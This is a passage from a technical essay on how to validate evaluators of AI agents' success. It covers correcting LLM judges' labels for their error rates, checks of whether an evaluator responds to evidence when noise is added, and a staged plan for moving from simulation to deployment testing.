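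The mistakes also make evaluators harder to tell apart. Distinguishing the constant evaluator from the perfect one took about 490 cases with true outcomes, but it takes about 11,600 with this judge's labels. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, applying the correction to each label reduces this to about 1,300. A reported success then counts as (1 − 0.3)/0.6 ≈ 1.17 and a reported failure as −0.5. These values are right on average, and the difference between two Brier scores is linear in the outcome, so the average difference is right too.

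People have to label some of the cases to learn those rates. If they check 100 true successes and 100 true failures, the corrected success rate for runs with the sign has a standard error of about 0.044, no matter how many runs the judge labels. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small sample of each kind and then collecting more labels where the judge's errors add most to the uncertainty.

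The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the agent really succeeded. Suppose the judge's specificity is only 0.5 for transcripts without the sign, perhaps because failures look more convincing in those transcripts. The judge will then report a success rate of 0.828 for them, and the formula will adjust this to 0.88, although the true rate is 0.82.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for answers from one model and 1.38 for answers from another, where random guessing would give 1. Using the same pair of error rates to correct both models' scores gave a difference in accuracy that had the wrong sign, with high confidence. A tester should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each agent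 and each important kind of transcript, and be wary of any correction when the sum is close to 1.

### Checking whether the evaluator uses the evidence

A tester can also degrade the evidence and check whether the evaluator's performance falls. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose adding increasing noise to the inputs, measuring performance several times at each level, and fitting a straight line to the results. If performance doesn't fall significantly as the noise grows, they advise against trusting the model with that task. The check requires outcomes or correct labels but not known probabilities.

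Adding noise lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on all four text datasets that Khomiakov and Frellsen tried. On tables of numbers, noise significantly lowered performance in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. They suggest that in the other tasks the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorized data. Its median accuracy without noise was lower on the classification tasks where noise had no significant effect (0.62 against 0.69), but the 95% interval for that gap includes zero. Performance can also stay the same for a harmless reason, such as the noise being in columns that don't matter.

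In the hand-off world, the tester could delete the warning sign from a growing share of the transcripts that contain it. If an evaluator reports 0.54 with the sign and 0.82 without it, its expected Brier score would rise from 0.173 to 0.183 when half of the signs are deleted, and to 0.192 when all are. The constant evaluator's score would stay at 0.1875, showing that it ignores the sign. Passing this test shows only that an evaluator uses the evidence, because one that reports 0.10 too much in every case would also pass.

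### From the simulator to deployment

A team can combine these methods, using known probabilities to test the evaluator and the metrics, and real outcomes to test the deployment.

1. Test the evaluator in simulated worlds with known probabilities, once with the rules stated and once with only examples. Fix or reject evaluators with large errors.
2. Change the base rates, the links between warning signs and the wording, and check that the estimates follow the new probabilities. Keep some worlds unseen for a final test.
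3. Rehearse the deployment test in the simulator. Draw one outcome per case, add the judge's errors and see whether the planned analysis recovers the evaluator's known error. This also shows how many real cases the team will need.
4. Compare simulated transcripts with real ones before collecting any outcomes. If warning signs, lengths or types of action differ in frequency, revise the simulator or expect larger errors.
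5. Run the evaluator on real agents without acting on its reports, where that is safe, and record each report before the outcome is known. Have people check enough of the judge's labels to estimate its error rates for each agent.
6. Score the reports with a proper scoring rule, and compare them with the corrected success rates, particularly near the threshold where decisions change. If the reports are consistently too high or too low, adjust them and test the adjustment on new cases.
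7. Once the evaluator is in use, keep collecting outcomes from a random share of the cases in which it would normally intervene. Repeat the deployment test whenever the agent, its tools or its tasks change.
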